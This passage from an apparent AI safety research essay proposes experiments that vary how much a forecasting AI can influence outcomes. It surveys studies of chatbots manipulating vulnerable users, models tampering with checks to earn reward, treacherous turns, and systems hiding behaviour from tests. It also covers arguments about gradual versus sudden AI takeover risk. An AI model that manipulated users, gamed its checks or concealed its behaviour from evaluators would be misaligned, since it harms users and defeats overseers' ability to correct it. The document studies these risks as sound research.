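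An experimenter can also vary how much the outcome matters. *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception* does this without training. A model reports a performance figure, and a budget depends on whether that figure is above 90%. The evidence in the prompt puts the true value well below that. The current budget is $3 million, and the proposed budget ranges from nothing to $6 million in half-million steps. The author samples 50 responses for each condition. The model's answer always decides the outcome, so only the stake varies.

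The stakes shouldn't affect an answerer that only maximises its Brier score, because the score doesn't depend on the size of the budget in question. If an answerer in a leverage experiment exaggerated more when more money was involved, something other than the score would be influencing its answers. A few questions with different stakes would be an easy way to check for this.

### Manipulating some users and not others

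*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the user and rated each conversation. Most of the experiments used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. The researchers used the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as positive training examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as negative ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

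One of their four settings involved outcome-shaping in nearly the sense used here. Users asked the chatbot whether to try something risky. A simulator estimated from the conversation how likely the user was to go ahead, and drew the decision with that probability. Users who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which greatly increased the proportion of users who went ahead and so raised its reward. However, the researchers didn't vary how strongly the advice affected the decision, and they acknowledge that rewarding users for risky choices was unrealistic.

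One experiment varied the share of users open to manipulation, with the chatbot acting as a therapist. These "gameable" users gave high ratings when the chatbot encouraged their harmful habits, while other users preferred sound advice. The chatbot could see notes about each user, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to treat the rest appropriately.

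*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs*, a forum post about the work, reports almost no difference in how often the chatbot harmed gameable users across the shares of such users tested. It suggests that the number of gameable users in the training data may matter more than their share, as long as the chatbot can tell them apart from other users.

This flat curve doesn't show how behaviour depends on the amount of leverage. Reducing the share of gameable users didn't reduce the reward for manipulating each one, so a perfect reward-maximiser would also have treated them the same way at every share. The corresponding forecasting experiment would give the AI full leverage on 2% of questions, visibly marked, and none on the rest. For events with a 30% chance, the best answers would improve the average Brier score by 0.0042. Leverage of 0.02 on every question has the same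 average, but the best answers would improve the score by only about 0.000017, roughly 250 times less. Williams and colleagues showed that models can learn to exploit a strong incentive that applies to few cases, but learning to exploit a weak one that applies to every case could be much harder.

Follow-up experiments with equal numbers of gameable and other users made the two groups harder to distinguish. In one, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to use it to tell the groups apart. In another, both groups started with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out the user's type during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. Williams and colleagues expect these figures to depend on the share of gameable users, because a chatbot that is unsure of a user's type has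 to weigh both possibilities.

If the chatbot couldn't tell the two groups apart, it would have an incentive to manipulate only when the share of gameable users passed a threshold. For example, if a harmful reply raises a gameable user's rating by 2 points and lowers another user's by 3, it raises the average rating only if more than 60% of users are gameable. An experimenter could set this up by giving both groups identical opening messages and ending each conversation after one reply. Varying the share of gameable users would change the average reward for manipulation smoothly, as varying leverage does, but the best reply would still switch suddenly at 60%.

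Standard tests missed the targeted behaviour because they didn't include the cues that triggered the trained model's harmful replies. On two tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and one of toxic language, the original model scored 0.14, 0.31 and 0.12, where higher is worse. The model trained with 2% gameable users scored slightly better, at 0.13, 0.30 and 0.10.

The researchers also asked the trained chatbots to write out their reasoning, which had not been part of the training. The chatbots occasionally described exploiting a user's weakness, but far more often they argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. An experimenter who searched an answerer's reasoning only for open statements about influencing the outcome could therefore miss most of the relevant passages. A forecaster might instead give a plausible argument that the bank is safer than it looks.

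### Showing the model how to cheat

Khalifa and colleagues varied how much cheating a model had seen before reinforcement learning. The task was an arithmetic puzzle presented as a coding exercise. The model could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the files that defined and checked it. The researchers could calculate whether each answer was really correct, but they didn't use that information in training.

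Of eight models trained this way without first seeing any examples, only two learned to cheat. The other six then received about 15,600 example solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which happened to involve cheating. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached peak cheating rates of 80–90%, while Llama-3.1-8B, which is about the same size, stayed near zero.

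To measure the effect of the examples, Khalifa and colleagues gave three smaller models 2,000 examples each, 5%, 10% or 20% of which showed cheating. The table shows the approximate rates at which the models' cheating levelled off.

| Model | 5% cheating examples | 10% and 20% cheating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80%, reached more slowly | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |

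A higher share made Llama-3.2-3B cheat earlier in training but didn't change its final rate of cheating. It also made the two Qwen models cheat earlier, and it changed their final rates. An experimenter who measured only the final rate would conclude that the share had no effect on the Llama model, while one who stopped training early might see a large effect.

The results also suggest that the share of cheating examples mattered more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B cheated less than 20% of the time after training on the larger dataset with about 190 cheating examples (1.2%), but about 80% of the time after training on the smaller dataset with only 100 (5%). However, the larger dataset also contained many more honest examples. Khalifa and colleagues note the contrast with earlier work by Souly and colleagues (2025), who found that a fixed number of harmful examples was enough regardless of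 dataset size.

Three doses are too few to establish the shape of the curve, and the comparison had no arm with 2,000 honest examples and no cheating examples. The model might have cheated even in that arm, since Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct was one of the two models that learned to cheat without any examples. It cheated about 60% of the time, which is higher than any rate for Qwen2.5-3B in the table, so honest examples may have suppressed some of the cheating.

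This experiment varied the models' prior exposure to cheating examples and kept the reward for cheating the same in every arm. The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had seen cheating examples, nearly always disabled the check, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen none, changed the puzzle into one it could solve. A leverage experiment instead varies the reward and leaves the model's earlier training alone. Prior exposure could still affect its results, since models that had read different amounts about self-fulfilling prophecies might respond differently to the same leverage.

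### When cheating takes over during training

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied when reward hacking becomes dominant. They trained models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on coding problems with known loopholes, using 33 training setups and 325 runs. They defined onset as the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs exploited the loophole.

Deng and colleagues found that models that exploited a loophole more often before training didn't reliably reach onset sooner. One model took much longer to reach it than another with a lower initial rate. The same starting model also reached onset at very different times depending on the order of the questions, the learning rate and the number of attempts per question.

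Exploitation tended to start earlier when the model made more attempts at each question, probably because it had more chances to find a rare exploit. If an exploit appears in one output in a thousand, 16 attempts at a question have a 1.6% chance of including it, and 64 attempts have a 6.2% chance. In a leverage experiment, copies of the model with different amounts of influence should therefore make the same number of attempts at each question.

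Onset varied between runs of the same setup. For each of eight setups, Deng and colleagues used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of five others. The predictions were off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for the worst setup. One setup, with a lower learning rate, had no error, probably because none of its runs reached onset. The researchers recorded the last training step as the onset for such runs. Without that setup, the average error is about 27%.

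The main contribution was a simulator that predicts onset without a full training run. For each question, it tracks the chances that the model answers correctly, exploits the loophole, or does something else. It estimates how a reward for one output changes these chances, both on that question and on others. After being fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, it predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11.3%, less than half the error from using five real runs. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU hours in total, while a single run of the larger model took about 49. If each leverage run also took 49 GPU hours, the 90-run plan would take about 4,400, so a simulator fitted to small models could help choose the doses.

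These onsets are all points in training time, so a sudden takeover during one run doesn't mean the final behaviour will change suddenly between doses. The crude learner from earlier, whose habit of giving the best-scoring answer starts at 1%, illustrates the difference.

| Leverage λ | Scored answers until the habit reaches 50% | Habit after 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 919,000 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 172,000 | 13% |
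| 0.3 | 51,000 | 99% |
| 0.375 | 20,000 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 7,700 | nearly 100% |

At every level of leverage, the habit grows slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The time it takes to reach 50% falls steadily as leverage rises, with no abrupt change between 0.2 and 0.3. The last column jumps between those values only because training stopped after 100,000 answers. An experimenter should therefore plot both the time to onset and the final shift against leverage. For runs that never reach onset, it is better to record "later than the last step", because recording the last step itself would make slow runs look faster than they are.

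In the crude learner, the time to onset also depends much less on the initial rate than on leverage, which may be one reason the initial rate is a poor guide. If the learner started with the habit 0.1% of the time instead of 1%, it would take only about 50% longer to reach onset at any given leverage. Tripling the leverage from 0.1 to 0.3 makes onset about 18 times faster.

### Harder tasks and more capable models

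*Hack-Verifiable Environments* tested how task difficulty affects cheating in five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models played three puzzle games at five levels of difficulty. They had access to files that made cheating possible, and the software recorded whether they cheated. Cheating rose steadily with difficulty for most combinations of model and game. Each combination had only ten trials per level, so small reversals or jumps between levels could easily be chance.

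At low leverage, the Brier score rewards exaggeration only on lopsided questions, so it doesn't reward a forecaster for shaping outcomes on the hardest questions, which are the even ones. If an answerer shaped outcomes mainly on even questions at λ = 0.2, the reward for influence wouldn't explain it.

A further experiment varied how hard it was to cheat in a word game. At the easiest level, the prompt told the model where to find the solution file. At higher levels, the model had to search for it, and at the hardest the file was also encrypted. Three models cheated less and less as the difficulty rose. The other two cheated in all 30 trials at the easiest level and in none of the 30 trials at each of the other five. This drop may not reflect a sharp threshold in difficulty, because the first step changed the task from opening a known file to discovering that the file existed. Although the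 levels were numbered from 0 to 5, they probably weren't evenly spaced.

Telling the models that they would be rewarded for winning and punished for losing, or that another model would replace them if they lost, had little effect, though Claude and Gemini cheated less under this kind of pressure. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but did not eliminate it. None of these experiments trained the models, so they measure what the models already tended to do.

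Earlier work found sharper changes as models became more capable. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents with flawed rewards in four simulated environments and varied the agents' abilities, for example by changing the size of the network. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at the real task, and in some cases their behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of ability. In one case, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for the average speed of traffic. Small networks let the car merge, but larger ones stopped it before the motorway, which kept the other cars moving quickly and left this one stranded.

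*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) describes a similar "threshold-like pattern" in language models trained on coding tasks. A model with 1.5 billion parameters exploited the grader 8% of the time and scored 0.10 on a measure of understanding of the grader's weaknesses. Larger models developed this understanding and then began to exploit the grader. Although Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score for understanding, 0.82, it exploited the grader 48% of the time, less than the other models with similar training. The researchers suggest that its safety training partly held it back.

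In a leverage experiment, this is a further reason to check whether a copy that forecasts honestly can work out its influence.

### Comparing the shapes

| Experiment | What increased | How exploitation responded |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Change in the reward for a feature | In proportion, for small changes |
| Williams and colleagues | Share of users open to manipulation | Almost no change in the harm to those users |
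| Khalifa and colleagues | Share of cheating examples | Earlier onset, and a higher final rate in two of three models |
| Deng and colleagues | Training time | Eventual takeover, at times that varied between identical setups |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Difficulty of the honest task | Steady rise in most cases |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | Difficulty of cheating | Steady fall in three models, immediate drop to zero in two |
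| Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt | Ability of the agent | Abrupt change in some cases |
| *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* | Size of the model | Threshold-like rise |

The gradual responses mostly came from changing how much a behaviour was rewarded or how hard the honest alternative was, while the sharpest came from changing whether the model could find or carry out the exploit. This pattern rests on a handful of experiments with different models and measures, so it may not hold up. If it does, raising leverage could produce a gradual response because it increases the reward for exaggerating, or a sharp one because an answerer might not detect that reward among noisy outcomes until leverage is high enough.

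Results from one kind of task may also be poor predictors of results from another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* compared six leading models in six environments, using 13,590 scenarios. The models' rankings by how often they manipulated others were almost unrelated across environments, with an average correlation of 0.055. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* found similar variation between types of cheating. GPT-5.4-mini exploited a bug in the game's code in 40% of trials, but never used the other three types of cheating available.

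## What a smooth curve or a sudden onset would show

People who hold the two views mostly argue about capable AI in general and rarely about forecasts or leverage. How a dose-response curve bears on their dispute therefore depends on which parts of their reasoning also apply to a question-answering AI that is scored.

### The case for a threshold

Bostrom's treacherous turn began as an objection to testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves well. *Treacherous turns in the wild* (Muehlhauser, 2021) quotes his argument that good behaviour during the test helps an unfriendly AI reach its goals as much as a friendly one, so that behaviour doesn't show which kind of AI it is. Bostrom also thought that greater intelligence makes a weak AI safer but a strong one more dangerous. If so, someone extrapolating from weak systems would see a reassuring trend until the turn.

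Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) notes that the early good behaviour is not necessarily deliberate deception. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) analyses the deliberate case, in which a system performs well in training only because that serves some other goal, and probably stops performing well once it no longer needs to.

*The Problem*, by MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues that many alignment problems don't arise naturally in systems too weak to be dangerous, so developers would have to solve them on the "first critical try". In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares had earlier predicted a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities start to work far outside the conditions of its training but its alignment does not carry over.

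Gradual progress doesn't obviously defeat these arguments. One reply to Barak's post describes an AI whose estimate of its chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day. If it acts only when the estimate reaches 23%, it looks harmless for 22 days, even though its abilities grow smoothly throughout.

OpenAI's chief scientist shares some of this worry. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter systems work in situations increasingly unlike their training. Pachocki expects further jumps in capability at least as large as recent ones, and wants AIs to keep human values whether or not they believe anyone is supervising them. Even so, Pachocki argues that the ability to check alignment by experiment may currently matter even more than the methods for producing it.

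### The case for continuity

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the most exact statement of the continuity assumption, which is that general capabilities should rise fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, though not necessarily with calendar time. If so, developers can prepare for the improvements they can foresee and don't need to be ready for an arbitrarily powerful system. The plan can still work if there are some surprises, provided that they are rare, confined to narrow skills, and don't take a model from incapable to reliable in one step. The paper reports only a few cases in which a larger model scored over 90% on a task where a smaller one did no better than guessing. It describes threshold effects as the best argument against the assumption, since some level of coherent reasoning might unlock many abilities at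 once.

However, smooth growth in ability doesn't guarantee smooth growth in bad behaviour, as the 23-day example illustrates. Barak argues directly that an AI's tendency to act covertly should also change gradually between generations, so people would see failures of increasing size. For all of these failures to stay hidden, each generation would have to conceal its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else. There would also be many copies of AIs from several companies, and some would probably get caught. Barak accepts that people might explain the failures away and end in disaster anyway, but they would have missed many chances rather than one.

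The case also depends on repeated correction. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one cycle, in which internal use of a new model exposed failures and the company paused access, improved its tests and safeguards, and then restored limited access. This is some evidence that developers can recover from surprises, although the existing tests had missed these failures.

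According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, argued that the company's 2025 statement of the continuity view made it more inclined to release models unless there was overwhelming evidence of immediate danger. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* asked what "continuous" meant and argued that OpenAI should have to prove the assumptions behind its plan. OpenAI itself had called lessons from earlier models useful but "not definitive" for future ones.

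In the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Clara Collier, a critic of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, identified what may be the real disagreement, which is whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance. Collier expects a wide range of systems that outperform human experts but still can't take over the world, and thinks the result will depend on how people respond to them. The opposing argument is that a weak AI's failed takeover attempt teaches something, but doesn't give anyone experience with an AI that could succeed. *Sharp left turn discourse* contains a similar exchange. One writer is optimistic because of the experience gained with each generation of models, and another objects that the absence of a sharp turn so far doesn't prove that one will never come.

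Both sides can therefore accept smooth progress and still disagree about whether lessons from weaker systems carry over. A leverage experiment tests a small part of that question by checking whether the way a model behaves with little influence predicts how an identical model behaves when trained with more.

### Three causes of a sudden onset

A sudden onset could come from the incentive, from noisy learning, or from a strategic change in the answerer. Only a strategic change would support the threshold view.

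The incentive alone can produce a sudden onset. On even questions under the Brier score, the best answer jumps away from 50% once leverage passes one half. The 23-day example has the same structure, with a payoff that crosses a threshold. An experimenter who chose the scoring rule can calculate the threshold, but nobody can do so for an AI whose goal they don't know.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) found that changing the balance of rewards can move an onset. It studied models that mostly solved problems properly for a while during training and then went back to cheating. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training update. As they lowered the limit from 50 to 10, two small models returned to cheating earlier and earlier. These onsets were points in training time rather than levels of leverage, but the starting models were the same at every limit.

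When learning is noisy, an incentive that grows gradually can still produce a sudden onset, as it did for the crude learner. The reward for influence is too small to detect among random outcomes until leverage is high enough.

In a strategic change, the answerer comes to model its influence and use it across questions. Rubi and Johannes call an oracle "consequence-aware" if it takes the effects of its prediction into account when choosing it, and "myopic" if it considers each prediction separately. The threshold view mainly concerns answerers that are consequence-aware and not myopic, since these might accept a worse score on one question to make many others easier. Rubi and Johannes add that historical training data contain no examples of the oracle affecting an outcome, so training on them doesn't determine which kind of oracle emerges.

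According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), training on seemingly harmless shortcuts can teach a model to treat its evaluator as separate from the task, and the habit can transfer to other tasks. This makes a strategic change more plausible but doesn't show that the change would be sudden.

*Linked questions* could help detect one. During training, each answer affects only its own outcome and earns only its own score. Afterwards, the experimenter shows a copy of the AI a log in which the answer to one question changes the chances of other events. Suppose the first event has a 30% chance that no answer can change. A second event would have a 50% chance on its own, but the first answer influences it with a leverage of 0.5. An honest answer of 30% brings the second event's chance to 40%. Answering 23% instead lowers the expected score on the first question by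 about 0.005 but raises it on the second by 0.008, because the second event becomes more predictable.

With ten such events, the best first answer is 0%. It loses 0.09 on the first question and gains 0.0525 on each of the others. If each of the ten events would otherwise have a 90% chance, the best first answer becomes 100%. A copy that treats each question separately would answer 30% in both cases, and a copy with a fixed habit of exaggerating would answer too low in both. Training never rewarded moving the first answer in whichever direction improves the scores on the others.

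| Check | Incentive | Noisy learning | Strategic change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the onset match a bend in the ideal curve? | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| Captured share as leverage rises | Stays level | Jumps | Jumps |
| Onset when the reward is the calculated average score | Unchanged | Moves to lower leverage | May also move |
| Answers to linked questions | Same as to unlinked ones | Same as to unlinked ones | Shift in whichever direction helps |

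Removing the noise can't by itself distinguish between the last two columns, because a clearer reward might also help a model discover a strategy sooner. Three results together would be convincing evidence of a threshold in leverage. Low-dose copies would match the control, with estimates precise enough to rule out all but a small difference. The jump in captured share would remain after the noise was removed, and copies would answer linked questions strategically only at doses above the jump. If the control also answered linked questions strategically, the tendency would have existed before any training on influence, so it could not have started at a threshold of leverage.

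### What each result would mean

**A smooth rise in every run** would favour the continuity view for that model and training method, especially if captured share stayed level. But a gradual change can be hard to notice. Forecasts can become more accurate as the answerer's control grows, so people who check only accuracy would see weaker warning signs as the influence became more serious.

Without further checks, **a sudden onset** would be very weak evidence for the threshold view, because an ordinary scoring rule or too little training can also produce one. If the linked questions and the other checks pointed to a strategic change, it would be the strongest evidence for that view that the experiment could provide.

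A flat curve is good news about the tested model if the experimenter has confirmed that the leverage was real, that training rewarded influence, and that the copies could work out the best-scoring answer. In that case, a rewarded behaviour failed to appear. The result is much weaker evidence about how the danger changes with influence, because the threshold view also predicts a flat curve when every tested dose is below the threshold.

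A change can look smooth on average even when it is sudden in individual runs. Zhao and colleagues saw both patterns in one task, where performance rose steadily with model size for some random seeds and jumped for others. In such cases, the warning sign is a rise in the proportion of runs that switch behavior. Researchers who train hundreds of small models could watch that proportion rise, but a developer usually trains its largest model only once. If 5% of runs would switch, a single run has a 95% chance of not showing it, and even ten runs have only a 40% chance of including a switch. This result shouldn't much change a reader's view of the dispute, but it does make repeated runs look more valuable.

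Outcome-shaping that persists after the leverage is gone is evidence about whether people can correct a problem, not about how suddenly it appears. At zero leverage, announcing 15% for a 30% event worsens the score by 0.0225 on average, so further training should remove the exaggeration. If the exaggeration survived long retraining, and the copy's answers were varied enough for training to work, then early warnings would be less useful than proponents of the continuity view assume.

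Retraining might also suppress the behaviour without removing it. To check, the experimenter can retrain a copy until it is honest, restore its leverage and see how long the exaggeration takes to return. If it returns in a tenth of the time a fresh copy takes to develop it, some effect of the first round of training remained after the retraining.

### A worked update

The probabilities in this example are illustrative and don't come from data. Suppose a reader starts out giving each view a 50% chance of being right about answerers, and expects a single experiment on one fairly small model to turn out as follows:

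| Result | Chance if continuity is right | Chance if threshold is right | Updated belief in threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth in every run | 35% | 20% | 36% |
| Smooth on average, sudden in each run | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Sudden, explained by incentive or noise | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Sudden, with signs of a strategic change | 2% | 10% | 83% |
| Flat | 18% | 25% | 58% |

For a smooth result, Bayes' rule gives

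$$\frac{0.5\times0.20}{0.5\times0.20+0.5\times0.35}\approx 0.36.$$

The reader's belief in the threshold view falls from 50% to 36%. The drop is no larger because the threshold might lie in capability, or in models larger than the one tested. Someone certain that it lies only in capability would enter the same number in both columns and stay at 50%.

If the experimenter reported a sudden onset without finding its cause, the reader would have to combine the two rows for sudden onsets. The reader's belief in the threshold view would then rise only to 58%, compared with 83% if the checks had identified a strategic change. At least on these numbers, the checks are therefore worth more than additional levels of leverage.

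When another laboratory repeats the experiment on the same model, the result justifies a smaller update than the first one did. Repetition can rule out a bug or an unlucky set of seeds, but it doesn't settle whether the finding holds for larger models.

### Leverage is not capability

The main objection to this design is that it varies how much influence the answerer has, while the threshold view is largely about how capable the answerer is. A small model's behavior might change smoothly as its influence increases because it learns only a slight bias in its answers. A larger model might work out how the environment operates and behave quite differently at the same levels of influence.

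An experimenter can respond by repeating the experiment at several model sizes. Testing four models from one family, with 1, 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, at six levels of leverage would take 240 runs, with ten for each combination of model and leverage. If a run of the 4-billion-parameter model took 49 GPU hours, as in Deng and colleagues' coding experiments, and GPU hours rose in proportion to model size, the whole experiment would take about 62,000 GPU hours. The largest model would account for three-quarters of them.

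It is hard to guess whether more capable answerers would exploit their influence more or less. In earlier work with flawed rewards, exploitation sometimes appeared abruptly as agents became more capable. But *SpecBench* (2026), which compared coding models' scores on visible and hidden tests, found less reward hacking in stronger models. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests. The weaker ones dropped further on the hidden tests, but even the strongest did worse on them. More capable answerers might become better at exploiting influence, or better at understanding that people want an honest forecast.

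The experimenter would check whether the onset moves or sharpens as models grow. Sharpening alone wouldn't establish a strategic change, because larger models may just learn more reliably, which would narrow the range of leverage over which runs switch from honest to outcome-shaping. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, a model with half a billion parameters succeeded in some runs and failed in others, while a model three times as large succeeded consistently on the same data.

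If the experimenter defines the onset as a 10-point shift on 30% questions, it can't fall below a leverage of 0.25 in a model that only maximises its Brier score, because even a perfect maximiser shifts by just 10 points at that leverage. The fraction of the ideal shift that each model makes at a fixed leverage is a better measure than the position of the onset. If this fraction is 10%, 25% and 40% for the three smaller models at a leverage of 0.4, a straight line predicts 55% for the largest. The experimenter can register that prediction before training the largest model, which makes this a fair test of whether smaller models give informative warning.

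With only ten runs per cell, however, the test is rough. If the spread between runs is 5 points, chance could make the result differ from the prediction by about 19 percentage points, or 27 if each shift is measured against a ten-run control. If each run were either fully honest or a perfect maximiser, the margin would be more than 50 points, and the test could rule out almost nothing.

The steps between sizes are also large. If developers increase training data in proportion to model size, each fourfold step in size takes about sixteen times as much computation. The dramatic jumps that Google DeepMind found in past models came with increases in computation of roughly tenfold or more. A gradual change could look like a jump because the grid has no models in between, so experimenters who see an apparent jump would need to test intermediate sizes.

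Even a finer grid would not test the condition that matters most to the threshold view, which is an AI having power over people. In every cell, people can retrain or delete the answerer whenever they like, even if it has complete leverage over a fictional bank. The treacherous turn is about what an AI does once it has power over them. One reply to Barak makes the general point that even if failures progress continuously from ones people can learn from to ones that kill them, people would still need to generalise from the first kind to the second.

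The grid can therefore provide stronger evidence against the continuity view than against the threshold view. Smooth results in all 24 cells would do little to reduce the worry about AIs that can resist correction. A strategic change that appeared suddenly in one model, after smaller models had shown no sign of it, would be a direct example of the behavior of weaker systems giving no warning. Barak could fairly answer that discovering this in a harmless simulation is itself a useful warning.

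### Could a capable answerer hide it?

An answerer that recognised the experiment might forecast honestly whenever someone was testing it. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that evaluations need to allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically, for the results to remain informative about how those systems behave in use.

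Even unintelligent systems can come to hide a behavior from a test. *Treacherous turns in the wild* recounts how the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to reproduce faster. His program measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment, and so survived. An experimenter who discarded every copy of the AI that visibly shaped outcomes and kept training the rest could likewise select for copies that hide their influence. It is safer to keep the test results out of all decisions about which copies to train.

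Attempts to produce a treacherous turn in simple AI agents have had mixed results. For the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), researchers built environments in which the reward favoured behaving well under observation and turning later. No agent learned to do this through ordinary reinforcement learning, but the researchers could easily produce the behaviour by tampering with the training data or having agents imitate examples. *Investigating the Treacherous Turn in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also looked for ways to train such agents deliberately, starting from a simple learner by Michaël Trazzi. Agents built this way are useful for checking whether a test can catch concealment. The failure of the behaviour to arise naturally in small environments is weak evidence about language models, which were trained on a lot of text about how people test AI.

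A copy that hid its outcome-shaping during training by answering honestly at a leverage of 0.3 would score 0.009 worse on each 30% question, and the updates would push it towards exaggerating anyway. Hiding it only in separate tests would carry no penalty. The experimenter should therefore measure outcome-shaping in the training answers themselves, and make later tests look exactly like training. They can also label only some questions as part of an evaluation, with the same leverage on all of them. More honest answers to the labelled questions would be a sign of concealment.

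This works only on systems that sometimes reveal their intentions. Another reply to Barak describes a case where AIs above some level of ability can reliably hide their intentions, but only much more capable ones can take over. Researchers could then study only systems below the first level, but their methods would have to work up to the second. Barak agrees that systems that can hide this well are among the harder ones to study, but still expects current models to provide useful lessons. In the grid, honest answers from the largest model are therefore more ambiguous than honest answers from the smallest, unless other evidence, such as probes of the largest model's internal activity, also indicates honesty.

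### Does the training create the problem?

One could also object that rewarding outcome-shaping in an experiment will naturally produce it. The copies might even learn worse habits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, trained two models to exploit flawed rewards in coding tasks. During this training, o3-mini became more likely to deceive people about its tool use and to sabotage oversight, while both tendencies declined in a comparison model. Neither of the two models gave any misaligned answers on the study's main test, so the damage was limited.

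The objection is right that outcome-shaping in the trained copies doesn't show that ordinary forecasters already do it. The experiment tests what happens when training rewards influence, as it might if developers trained on live questions and people acted on the answers. The control is the closest thing to an existing forecaster, and it is tested in an environment where its answers affect outcomes for the first time. If it stays honest there while the trained copies don't, the danger comes from rewarding influence, and developers can avoid much of it by choosing a different training method.

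Side effects could still distort the curve. If training at high leverage made a copy more deceptive in general, it might answer linked questions strategically, and the onset would reflect a broad change in behaviour rather than a discovery about forecasting. To detect this, the experimenter should give every copy, including the control and those in the sham arm, the same tests of deception and sabotage. An abrupt, broad change at some dose would also matter to the threshold view, but would need a different explanation.
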